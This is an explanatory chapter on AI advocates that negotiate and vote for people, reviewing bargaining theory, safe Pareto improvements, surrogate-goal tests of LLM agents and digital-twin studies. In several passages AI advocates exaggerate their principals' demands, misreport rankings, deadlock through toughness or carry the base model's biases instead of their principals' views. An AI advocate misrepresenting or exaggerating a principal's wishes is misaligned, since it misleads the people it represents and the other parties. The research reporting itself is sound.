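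The table has an equilibrium in which each tenant sends a tough advocate with 40 per cent probability. Both advocates are then tough 16 per cent of the time, and each tenant expects £42 instead of the £50 they would get if both were flexible. Neither tenant can fix this alone, because promising to be flexible would give the other a reason to be tough. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, models toughness on a continuous scale, where every increase raises the risk of breakdown. The only equilibrium between two similar parties is an even split, so each runs that risk without getting a larger share than the other.

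People who wanted to bargain hard used to have to pay a lawyer or argue with their neighbours themselves, which most people dislike. Now they can tell an AI advocate to do it with one line in a prompt, and researchers have since measured how uncooperative instructions affect negotiations over policy. Large groups are especially prone to deadlock, because two immovable advocates are enough to cause it if their demands conflict. If each of the forty households had only a 5 per cent chance of sending such an advocate, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the building had at least two.

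Advocates can also deadlock by accident. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a creator's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent walks away after two. They never agree, even when a deal would suit both sides. Two people would probably notice the problem, but these agents could repeat the failure thousands of times.

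### Two limits that speed does not remove

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers voting rules that use rankings to pick a single winner without chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting. The theorem applies to the Schulze method. In the example of nine households, three had to change their rankings together to defeat text A, but the theorem guarantees that, for some other set of rankings, one household acting alone could get a better result by misreporting.

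The theorem does not establish how often such situations arise. In ordinary elections, few voters know enough about everyone else's rankings to exploit one, and most would not bother to work out how. An advocate that could predict the others' votes could test thousands of false rankings in seconds, so fast computing may make this problem worse.

A group can avoid the theorem's result by deciding a narrower question. If the tenants are deciding only on the size of the rent rise, and each prefers results closer to their own ideal figure, the committee can take the median of those figures. A tenant who wants 2 per cent when the median is 4 cannot lower it by claiming to want zero, because her figure is already below the median. The method stops working once the decision also covers the lift and the insulation, because the options no longer fall on a single scale.

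Suppose one tenant owns a parking space and another might buy it. Each knows what the space is worth to them but not to the other, the two values are independent, and neither tenant can be sure in advance that a sale makes sense. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, published in 1983, shows that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the space more, unless it forces someone to take part or brings in money from outside. The seller has a reason to overstate her value and the buyer has a reason to understate his, so some worthwhile deals fail.

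If each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between £0 and £100, the best voluntary procedure that pays for itself makes a sale only when the buyer values the space at least £25 more than the seller does. A sale would be worthwhile half the time but happens only about 28 per cent of the time. The missed deals are the less valuable ones, so the pair lose only about 16 per cent of the possible gain.

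Whether this qualifies the Coase theorem depends on what counts as a transaction cost. If hidden information counts, the theorem survives, but advocates do not eliminate transaction costs. Otherwise, bargaining can fail even without them. Faster offers make no difference, because claims about what a parking space is worth remain just as hard to check however many are exchanged.

Software might also help by letting people reveal less. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to know about maternity leave but fears what the question would signal. If both sides commit their agents in advance to asking every permissible question, asking this one signals nothing. This is a good idea for facts that someone can verify, such as an employer's leave policy, but it helps much less with finding out how badly a person wants a parking space.

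### Making honesty safe

Bargaining theory also offers ways around some of these problems. Myerson's 1979 article *Incentive compatibility and the bargaining problem* helped to establish the revelation principle, which applies to any procedure in which people have settled on their best ways of misreporting. A trusted mediator could ask everyone for the truth, apply each person's best misreport for them and then run the original procedure. Nobody would gain by lying to the mediator, because it would already misreport for them as well as they could themselves.

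Any result that a procedure can reach in equilibrium can therefore also be reached by one in which everybody is honest. For Ana and Ben, the honest version of Nash's rule gives each of them half whatever Ana says about her attitude to risk, so she can safely tell the truth. The principle also means that because no honest procedure can beat the parking-space limit, haggling can't beat it either, however fast it is or however many rounds it lasts.

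Strategic delegation needs a different remedy, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes one. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the delegates' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the delegates would have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won.

In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a delegate, who chooses whether to bring an army and whether to demand the desert. Bringing an army is better whatever the other side does, so both delegates bring one, and if both demand the desert there is a war. The countries can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home but to act as if conflicting demands were as bad as war. Each country's payoffs appear below, with Aliceland's first.

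| What the delegates do | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates pursue without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The delegates face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now leaves each country with 1 instead of −3. If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, the chance of a clash is 1 in 16, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The expected payoff rises whenever a clash is possible and stays the same otherwise.

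For this result to hold, the instructions must be public and binding, and each country's must take effect only if the other adopts the matching one. The delegates must never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. They must also treat the harmless clash as if it were a war. If they went by the real payoffs instead, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert outright, worth 2, would be worse off.

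Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for such improvements in more situations by letting the parties pay each other, destroy some of their own gains or sell a contract to an outsider. In one of their games, two players get 6 between them unless they clash, in which case they lose 18. Before playing, they sell a contract to an outsider. Under the contract, if their choices would produce a clash, they will instead take an outcome worth 6 and pay the holder 24. A clash still hurts them as much as before, so they have no reason to play differently. With a 1 in 36 chance of a clash, the contract is worth two thirds of a point. If the buyer pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

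In tests on randomly generated two-player games, safe improvements were available much more often when payments were allowed. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among these improvements, because one side could take more of the gain at the other's expense. The parties may therefore avoid the fight over the desert but still have to bargain over which safe improvement to use.

### What changes with language models

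Bargaining theory assumes that each representative knows its party's utility function. A language-model advocate learns what it can from a short interview and has to guess the rest. Few interviews cover attitude to risk, yet in the refund example the difference between a utility function of √*x* and one of *x* was worth a sixth of the money. An advocate that misjudged its principal's attitude to risk could therefore cost her as much as a clever lie would gain.

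The theory also assumes that the parties play well. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests this by comparing agents in supply-chain negotiations with the equilibrium that theory predicts. The paper notes that automation lets firms bargain with suppliers they could never have approached one by one, but also spreads systematic errors across all those deals. A flawed model may therefore produce thousands of bad contracts.

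Safe Pareto improvements work only if agents respond to the structure of a situation rather than its wording, and language models do not do this reliably. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a version meant to make threats harmless. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless the business leaves the market. The owner tells his agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and the owner loses nothing if the rival carries out the threat.

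The team wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly harmless one, and checked whether models reacted to both in the same way. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked much worse than fine-tuning or a three-step procedure. In the three-step version, a model detects the harmless threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one and then answers the rewritten version in a fresh context without the original. One reason to separate the steps is that a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that the threat is harmless. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so current models may follow the prompt better, though the other side would still need a reason to believe that they do.

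The usual calculations also treat the parties' choices as independent, but many advocates may run on the same model. In the game with the tough and flexible advocates, two copies of one model with similar instructions might both be tough more often than the 16 per cent that independent choices would produce, or they might just as well both be flexible. The result would depend on the model's tendencies, which the tenants would have no say in unless they could choose another supplier.

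Ratification also changes the game. Oesterheld and Conitzer's approach requires binding instructions, but a tenant who can reject the result has not bound herself. If Ben knows that Ana will get a report on Sunday offering her £30 or nothing, he can wait for her to overrule her tough advocate. The right to refuse therefore makes strategic delegation less effective. It also weakens safe Pareto improvements, because a tenant who dislikes the harmless outcome can reject it and return to the original fight.

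## Tests of whether a model can stand in for one person

Researchers have tested how faithfully a model represents a person in two main ways. Some put the model in the person's place during a group decision and check whether the outcome changes. Others ask the person and the model the same questions and compare the answers. The results of the two tests can differ, because a model that gets many small things wrong may still lead the group to the same outcome.

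### The same outcome in different words

Jarrett and colleagues, whose "digital representatives" write critiques in the Habermas Machine's procedure, first ask what a good representative has to get right. A perfect copy, which would be exactly as likely as the person to say any given thing in every situation, is too strict a standard because a person's wording often has no effect on the result. But comparing messages in isolation can be too lenient, because small mismatches may build up over several rounds.

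A looser standard, applied to each exchange, requires the model's next message to be worth as much on average as the person's would have been, under every scoring system in the test. If one of those systems gives points for politeness, a blunt advocate fails even when politeness makes no difference to the deal. The loosest standard, which Jarrett and colleagues adopt, concerns only the outcome that participants can expect from the procedure as a whole. A perfect copy meets all three standards. Any model that meets the exchange standard also meets the outcome standard, but a model can meet the outcome standard without meeting the exchange standard.

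They measure a model's shortfall as

max *L*( E[*Q*(*ω*)], E[*Q*(*ω*′)] ).

Here *ω* is the outcome when the people take part themselves, and *ω*′ is the outcome when models replace some or all of them. *Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E is the average over chance, and *L* measures how far apart the two averages are. Because the formula takes the maximum, the model must do well even under the least favourable procedure and *Q* in the test.

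Suppose a draft deal puts the insulation first. The woman on the fifth floor would have replied, "I'm sorry to be difficult, but I can't manage the stairs, so the lift has to come first." Her advocate writes, "Lift before insulation." A deal with the lift first is worth 10 to her, and any other deal is worth nothing. If each message would give her an 80 per cent chance of getting the lift first, each is worth 8 on average, and the advocate has represented her well even though it sounds nothing like her. If the advocate's blunt message lowers her chance to 60 per cent, it is worth 6, which is 2 less than her own reply.

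An advocate that raised her chance to 95 per cent would also count as a poor representative, because she would not have achieved that result herself. That rule makes sense for simulation, which is what Jarrett and colleagues want. But someone who sends an advocate because she is bad at arguing presumably hopes it will do better than she would.

### Replacing the critiques

For the test, Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. In each, a group of three to five people had gone through the Habermas Machine's procedure on a political question. The team fine-tuned 1-billion-weight and 30-billion-weight versions of Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model, to write the critiques.

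Each model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft statement, and a few paragraphs the same person had written about other questions. Adding demographic details, such as age, income and voting record, made almost no difference. Models that received these details in place of the person's other writing did much worse.

The team then took 330 discussions held out of training and replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with critiques written by a model. The mediator wrote a new revised statement, and a separate payoff model estimated how strongly each replaced participant would agree with it. Critiques from models without fine-tuning clearly lowered the estimated payoffs. Critiques from fine-tuned models lowered them little or not at all, even when they replaced the whole group's.

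Replacing one critique was an easy test because the mediator tends to disregard unusual ones. When a larger language model compared the new statements with the originals, even the smaller model without fine-tuning was only 13 per cent below the ceiling after replacing one critique, but it was 30 per cent below after replacing all of them.

One participant supported a tax on great wealth but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger fine-tuned model generated a critique with the same worry. The smaller one generated only agreement with the draft and praise for how well it captured the nuances. Such a bland critique does the participant no harm if the draft already covers her worry, so a model may score well on outcomes even when its critique misses her objection.

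The result covers only one step of the procedure. People wrote their own opinions on every question, so the models did not have to infer anyone's views on a new subject. The payoffs were also a model's estimates, and nobody asked the participants whether the critiques represented their views. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement would be the strongest test. They also used one mediator and one payoff model, whereas their definition concerns the worst case across many. Their warning against using the models as substitutes for accountable people is therefore consistent with both the evidence and their purpose.

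### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

An advocate that votes on hundreds of proposals would have to predict opinions that the person it represents has never stated. The 2024 study by Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested such predictions with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

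The team fine-tuned six language models on data from half of the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. For each new person, the models received a profile that included age, sex, education, location and political orientation. LLaMA-2 was right about 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon about 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

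The team also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's policies over one that was not in his programme, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model was right at least 80 per cent of the time. The models did better than the rule in 21 of the 24 comparisons of this kind. When both policies came from the same programme, a case in which the rule makes no prediction, the models were right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time.

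People's preferences therefore do not simply follow party lines, and the models captured some of the ways they depart from them. But the bundle rule is a weak baseline, because it ignores which policies are popular with everyone. The models also could not distinguish between two people with the same profile. In the block of flats, they would have predicted the same view of the lift for two retired women with similar politics, even if one lived on the ground floor.

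All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree. Some also changed their answer when the two policies appeared in the opposite order, and in some cases they were consistent less than 70 per cent of the time. Such inconsistency would be a serious flaw in an advocate.

Although the predictions missed one individual choice in four, they could still give a fairly good picture of the whole group's views. The choices of a random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. When the team added a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers, the figure rose to about 75 per cent.

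### Twins built from long interviews

Some of the researchers behind the virtual town of AI characters later built models of real people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on topics from childhood to views on social issues. The participants then took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

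The original result became the best-known figure in this field. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that twins built from the interviews matched people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins built from demographics alone scored about 70 per cent. The share of answers that the interview-based twins got right was lower than 85 per cent, because that figure is relative to people's own consistency.

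A 2026 revision repeats the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and reports the raw figures. Twins given only the interview predicted 69.4 per cent of the survey answers correctly, and twins also given the person's other survey answers predicted 72.8 per cent. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time, and always choosing the sample's most common answer would have been right 59.3 per cent of the time. The best twins' accuracy was therefore about two thirds of the way from that baseline to people's consistency with their own answers.

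A much shorter interview might work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. This is encouraging for a system that interviews each tenant for 15 minutes, although random excerpts from a two-hour interview probably cover more subjects than a 15-minute interview would.

The economic games are closer to bargaining, and there the extra information did not help. Participants had to decide, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or put into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions of twins with the interview and survey data were off by 0.29 on average. Twins with only demographics were off by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own repeated choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The twins behaved too much like players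 who maximise their earnings. After a long interview, an advocate may therefore describe its principal's politics well but still predict poorly how generous she would be with a neighbour.

Five of the researchers have a commercial interest in simulation. Three co-founded Simile, which develops simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. The study's design, data collection and first analyses came before both companies were founded, but the revisions came after.

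### Weaker results from other twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which each person had answered more than 500 questions. They invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and gave the twins the same tasks. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles.

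The twins scored 74.8 per cent on a measure that gives credit for near misses. The same language model scored 73.4 per cent with no information about the person, and random answers scored 62.9 per cent. The hundreds of answers about each person therefore raised the score by only 1.4 percentage points.

For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For twins that had only demographic information, it was 0.145. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did.

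Twins performed better in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which used questions from an existing household survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 panel members and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best version reached 78.8 per cent accuracy and a correlation of 0.590. However, a model with no personal information also answered many of the questions correctly, because most people gave the same answer to them.

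### Why the figures differ

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates* to find out how much of this accuracy depends on knowing the person. In all four, the average answer that other people gave to the same question was more accurate than the models' predictions.

The table below shows two of their comparisons alongside the survey result from Park and colleagues. All figures are percentages. They are comparable only within a row, because the first row counts exact matches and the other two give credit for near misses.

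| Test | Twin with personal data | Prediction that ignores the person | Same people asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, Park and colleagues | 72.8 | 59.3 | 79.5 |
| Twin-2K-500, rescored by Ahn and colleagues | 72.7 | 75.6 | 81.6 |
| New studies by Peng and colleagues, rescored by Ahn and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | not measured |

Dividing by people's own consistency can hide a weak result. In the second row, the twins reach 89 per cent of retest accuracy, but the average answer reaches almost 93 per cent. The average is available only if someone has already asked other people the question, so it could not replace an advocate on a new subject. It shows how high a score is possible without knowing anything about the person.

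The same problem affects correlations. If a researcher correlates one person's answers with her twin's across many questions, the correlation can be high just because nearly everyone gives high answers to some of the questions. Correlating many people's answers to a single question with their twins' answers avoids this. Peng and colleagues used this second method, and point out that the much higher correlations in the original interview study were calculated across questions for each person.

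Twins can also get better at showing how people differ without getting closer to anyone's actual answer. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate a feeling as 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographic information answer 3 for both, and twins given full information answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off either way, but only the second pair shows which person feels it more strongly. That might be enough to form balanced discussion groups, but it would not help a tenant whose limit was 4 per cent if the advocate accepted 5.

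People's inconsistent answers limited how well the twins could predict them, but most of what the twins missed was stable. Ahn and colleagues tested this with questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that about 61 per cent of the remaining variation between people was stable.

Most of the stable part was specific to the question. A person may like spending on lifts more than her neighbours do and spending on insulation less, and a general description of her will not reveal either preference. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. On the new studies, the more recent models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning on people's earlier answers made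 the predictions of individual differences worse.

The exception was ten items about support for particular policies, where the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the question-specific part, against less than a hundredth on the other items. This helps explain why predictions of political choices can look better than predictions of behaviour in general. But political choices are not always easier to predict, since Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others in their studies.

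How well a model predicts a person's answers probably depends a great deal on how similar the new questions are to the old ones. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but the remaining transcripts still contained the answers to about one in ten scored questions and grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used largely new tasks. In another dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, a model fine-tuned on 170 studies explained 7.6 per cent of people's differences from the average in those studies and 0.7 per cent in 40 new ones.

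This also explains why Jarrett and colleagues' experiment had a good result while twins did poorly. The models in that experiment started with the person's recent opinion on the question under discussion. For a tenant's advocate, a ten-minute interview about rent, the lift and the insulation would probably be more useful than a two-hour interview about her life. The risk is that the negotiation moves to something the interview did not cover, such as a bicycle shed, and the advocate has to infer her view from her general profile.

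No study has compared these designs on the same people with the same model. Part of the advantage in Park and colleagues' revised results may come from a newer model, and part from the interviews or the choice of questions.

### Lawmakers and parties

Politicians leave long public records, so a model of a lawmaker can be built from more evidence than a model of a tenant. In another chapter, Gudiño-Rosero built twins of Swiss lawmakers from votes, speeches and party documents dating from 2003 to 2023. The dataset covered 138 lawmakers from six parties. The twins then discussed 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026.

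For each party, a mediator drafted a statement from its lawmakers' positions, the twins commented, and the mediator revised the statement over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero then tested whether the final statement represented more of the party's internal factions than its official press release did. A faction counted as represented if its twins gave the statement an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5.

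The generated statements did better on 10 of 12 proposals for the Social Democrats and 9 of 10 for the centrist party Die Mitte. They did better on 7 of 11 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party and 3 of 7 for the small Evangelical People's Party. On a proposed climate fund, for example, Die Mitte's press release focused on the budget and existing programmes, while the generated statement also covered pressure on the cantons and the danger of centralisation.

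The comparison is biased towards the generated statements, because the twins that scored them had also supplied the comments used to improve them. Press releases also have other purposes, such as persuading voters and showing a united party. When Gudiño-Rosero based the ratings on the lawmakers' speeches about the proposals instead of their older records, the generated statements still did better for the left and centre on most proposals. For the Liberals, however, they did better on 3 of 7 proposals, down from 9 of 10.

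The two sets of ratings also show that the twins captured some parties better than others. For the press releases, the correlation between record-based and speech-based ratings was 0.68 for the Social Democrats, 0.54 for the Greens, 0.43 for the Liberals, 0.25 for Die Mitte and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that speakers on the right less often state the action they want, but cannot rule out bias in the model's training data. Because a model produced both sets of ratings, even a correlation of 0.68 does not establish that a twin would agree with the lawmaker it represents.

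### When mistakes cancel out and when they add up

Advocates that are right 80 per cent of the time misrepresent about one person in five on any given vote. The effect on the result depends on the direction of the mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a proposal that 600 support and 400 oppose, and 200 of their advocates vote the wrong way. If the error rate is the same on both sides, the proposal still passes by 560 votes to 440. If all 200 mistakes affect supporters, it loses by 600 votes to 400.

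| Direction of the mistakes | Supporters recorded as opponents | Opponents recorded as supporters | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally likely to suffer one | 120 | 80 | 560 to 440 in favour |
| Three quarters against the proposal | 150 | 50 | 500 to 500 |
| All against the proposal | 200 | 0 | 600 to 400 against |

The advocates are 80 per cent accurate in every row. If each advocate has an independent 20 per cent chance of erring, the first row is the average result, and the chance that the majority disappears is around one in a million. If all the mistakes go against the proposal, the result is exactly reversed.

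Independent mistakes matter more when the group is small or the vote is close. In the block of forty flats, with 24 households in favour and 16 against, they would turn the majority into a tie or a defeat about 23 per cent of the time. With 1,000 voters split 520 to 480, the figure would be about 18 per cent.

People's own changes of mind may largely cancel out, because one tenant's bad mood has little to do with another's. Advocates that run on the same language model are more likely to make the same errors. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of the underlying model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for healthcare, more favourable to regulating fees and more accepting of algorithms in hiring. A vote by the twins on any of those subjects could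 have gone the wrong way even if each twin had been fairly accurate on average.

Richer information reduced this problem in the revised study by Park and colleagues. Across 92 questions related to ideology, their best twins had almost no overall lean to the left or right. But on single questions, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.16 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If opinions follow a bell curve and the two sides divide at the midpoint, a shift of that size moves about 6 per cent of people from one side to the other, which could turn a 55 per cent majority into a minority. The corresponding gap in Peng and colleagues' studies was 0.35, enough to move about 14 per cent.

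Adding more advocates averages out their independent mistakes but does not remove a bias they share. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average answer from their twins was about as accurate as the average from ten randomly chosen people.

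## Experiments in which advocates settle policy questions

An advocate that predicts its principal's views well can still lose the argument or abandon them midway. Anthis and colleagues ran three experiments in which advocates negotiated, two with simulated principals and one with 746 real people.

The advocates represented 368 personas, fictional characters whose life stories a language model had written to reflect the make-up of the US population. A model played each persona in an interview and stated what the persona wanted, and the persona's advocate then joined a discussion with four other advocates. Using personas lets a researcher run thousands of discussions and vary the instructions at random, but Anthis and colleagues do not claim that the personas behave like real people.

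### Easy agreement on rules

In the first experiment, 1,000 groups of five advocates each wrote between three and ten rules for swarms of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The neutral drafting agent could end a discussion from round 5 onward if it judged that another round would change nothing, and it had to end the discussion by round 20. It ended all 1,000 at round 5.

Before the discussion, each persona named the one rule it most wanted. Afterwards, 90 per cent found that rule in their group's policy, and the average score for how well the policy represented them was 4.65 out of 5. When the personas judged a policy from another group, in which they had no advocate, 69 per cent still found their favourite rule and the average score was 3.97. Much of the agreement therefore did not depend on who was represented. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for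 some kind of action, while only 35 protected agents from punishment for reporting a problem.

The task also made agreement easy, because there was room for ten rules and only five advocates, so each could add two without anyone giving anything up. A tenants' committee could agree just as quickly on a text that promised a new lift, better insulation and affordable rent, and the conflict would appear only when somebody worked out the cost.

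This is why Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets, with four priorities for each of six topics. For AI and education, the priorities were equal access to AI tools, schoolwork without AI, protection from harm, and lessons about AI.

### Which instructions move a budget

To measure influence, Anthis and colleagues compare the budget a persona wanted with the one its group produced:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ|.

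Here *p*ᵢ is the percentage the persona wanted for priority *i*, and *g*ᵢ is the percentage the group gave it. Suppose a persona wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group settles on 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the total because money moved from one priority to another is counted twice. A score of 80 means the group would have to move 20 per cent of the money to match the persona's budget.

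A persona with typical preferences will be close to most budgets anyway, so a high similarity score does not prove that its advocate had influence. A better test is to compare the persona's own group with groups in which it had no advocate. In one run of 6,000 deliberations, the average similarity was 74.99 for the persona's own group and 68.77 for other groups on the same topic. Having an advocate in the discussion therefore raised similarity by about 6.2 points, closing a fifth of the gap between the persona's budget and an outside group's.

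Simple averaging might have done about as well. If the personas' budgets were independent and followed a bell curve, and each group took the average of its five, a persona would be about 18 per cent closer to its own group's budget than to another group's. The negotiation may have done little more than split the difference, which is reasonable but could be done with a simple calculation.

The main experiment, with 5,947 deliberations, randomly varied six things: how long an advocate's messages were, how cooperative it was, whether it argued for specific percentages, when it spoke in each round, which language model it ran on, and whether it argued from logic and evidence or from emotion and identity. All but the last affected the outcome.

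The 6,000-deliberation run used the same design with five of Google's Gemini models and produced the same pattern. Its effects were as follows, with the first two scaled up from the average effects of ten extra words and of one step on a ten-point scale.

| Change to the advocate | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
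| Argues for the principal's exact percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.5 |
| Exaggerates the principal's percentages instead of giving no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaks fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Runs on the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |
| Most analytical instead of least analytical | no clear effect |

On a budget of £1 million, 3.4 points is £34,000 spent where the principal wanted it. Each effect is modest, but together they could matter a lot. If the effects add up, a highly cooperative advocate that writes five-word messages, gives no numbers and speaks first would reach a similarity of about 69, roughly what a persona could expect if nobody in the group represented it. An uncooperative advocate that writes 100-word messages, gives exact numbers and speaks last would reach about 80.

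The choice of company made more difference to an advocate's influence than the choice of Gemini model. In the main experiment, advocates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fell in between, with no clear differences among them. If people chose their own advocates, some would have an advantage before giving any instructions.

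The result for cooperativeness fits the theory of strategic delegation. But the drafting agent had to produce a budget whatever the advocates did, so the experiment measured the benefit of stubbornness without its main risk, which is that two tough advocates fail to reach a deal. That risk was present in the block of flats, where the landlord could walk away.

The gain from stating exact percentages may come more from information than from persuasion. Anthis and colleagues told the interviewing advocates not to ask for a numerical split and the personas not to volunteer one, so an advocate had to guess the percentages unless further instructions supplied them. Longer messages may help for a similar reason, because they give the drafting agent more information about what the principal wants. A designer could remove much of this inequality by asking every principal for numbers and giving every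 advocate the same word limit.

Exaggeration worked less well than bargaining theory might suggest. Advocates that exaggerated waited for the first draft and then asked for far more than their principals wanted. If a persona wanted 60 per cent for a priority and the draft allocated 40, the advocate would demand 100. In the main experiment, advocates that gave honest numbers gained significantly more than those that exaggerated. In the Gemini run, the two groups did about equally well.

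This result is encouraging, but the exaggeration was crude. An advocate that asked for 70 per cent might sound more reasonable than one that asked for everything. The exaggerators also lost a round by waiting, and their score fell if they won more than the persona wanted, such as 75 per cent when it wanted 60.

The advantage of speaking last is the hardest to justify, because the principal has done nothing to earn it. The last advocate can answer all the others, and its points may be freshest when the drafting agent rewrites the budget immediately afterward. A system could change the order every round. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each advocate a limited number of messages to use when it likes, but they have not tested this.

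### What people thought of being represented

For the third experiment, Anthis and colleagues recruited 814 US adults online and excluded 68 who failed an attention check. The remaining 746 tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In direct discussion, the participant debated a budget with four AI agents that played personas. In the advocate process, an AI advocate interviewed the participant and then took their place in a similar discussion. In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with personas and wrote the budget alone.

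At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with each process from 1 to 10. Direct discussion averaged 7.6, the advocate 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. The paper's headline result is that advocates "recovered" 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap and 82 per cent of the fairness gap. Both figures describe where the advocate process falls between the other two:

share recovered = (advocate − single AI) ÷ (direct discussion − single AI).

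If the single AI scored 6 and direct discussion scored 8, an advocate that recovered 68 per cent of the difference would score 7.36. The 68 per cent is not the share of people who were satisfied.

The headline figure uses the most favourable of three measures of satisfaction. The table below gives the differences in standard deviations. The shares for the second and third measures are calculated from those differences.

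| Measure | Advocate above single AI | Direct discussion above single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final comparison of all three processes | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The gaps are also fairly small. On the satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored only 0.12 standard deviations above the advocate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of direct discussion would beat a randomly chosen rating of the advocate about 53 per cent of the time. There was no clear difference between the two on fairness, which covered matters such as bias, consistency and influence over the outcome.

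People generally thought that their advocates represented them accurately and did not put words in their mouths. How they rated their advocates on these points explained almost none of the remaining preference for direct discussion, so better predictions alone may not eliminate that preference. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent "was steamrolled". But when people had to speak for themselves, some found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

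Participants whose advocates happened to be less cooperative liked being represented, compared with direct discussion, more than other participants did. People may therefore choose tough advocates even if they never learn that toughness affects budgets. A company that tuned its advocates for customer satisfaction could make them all more stubborn.

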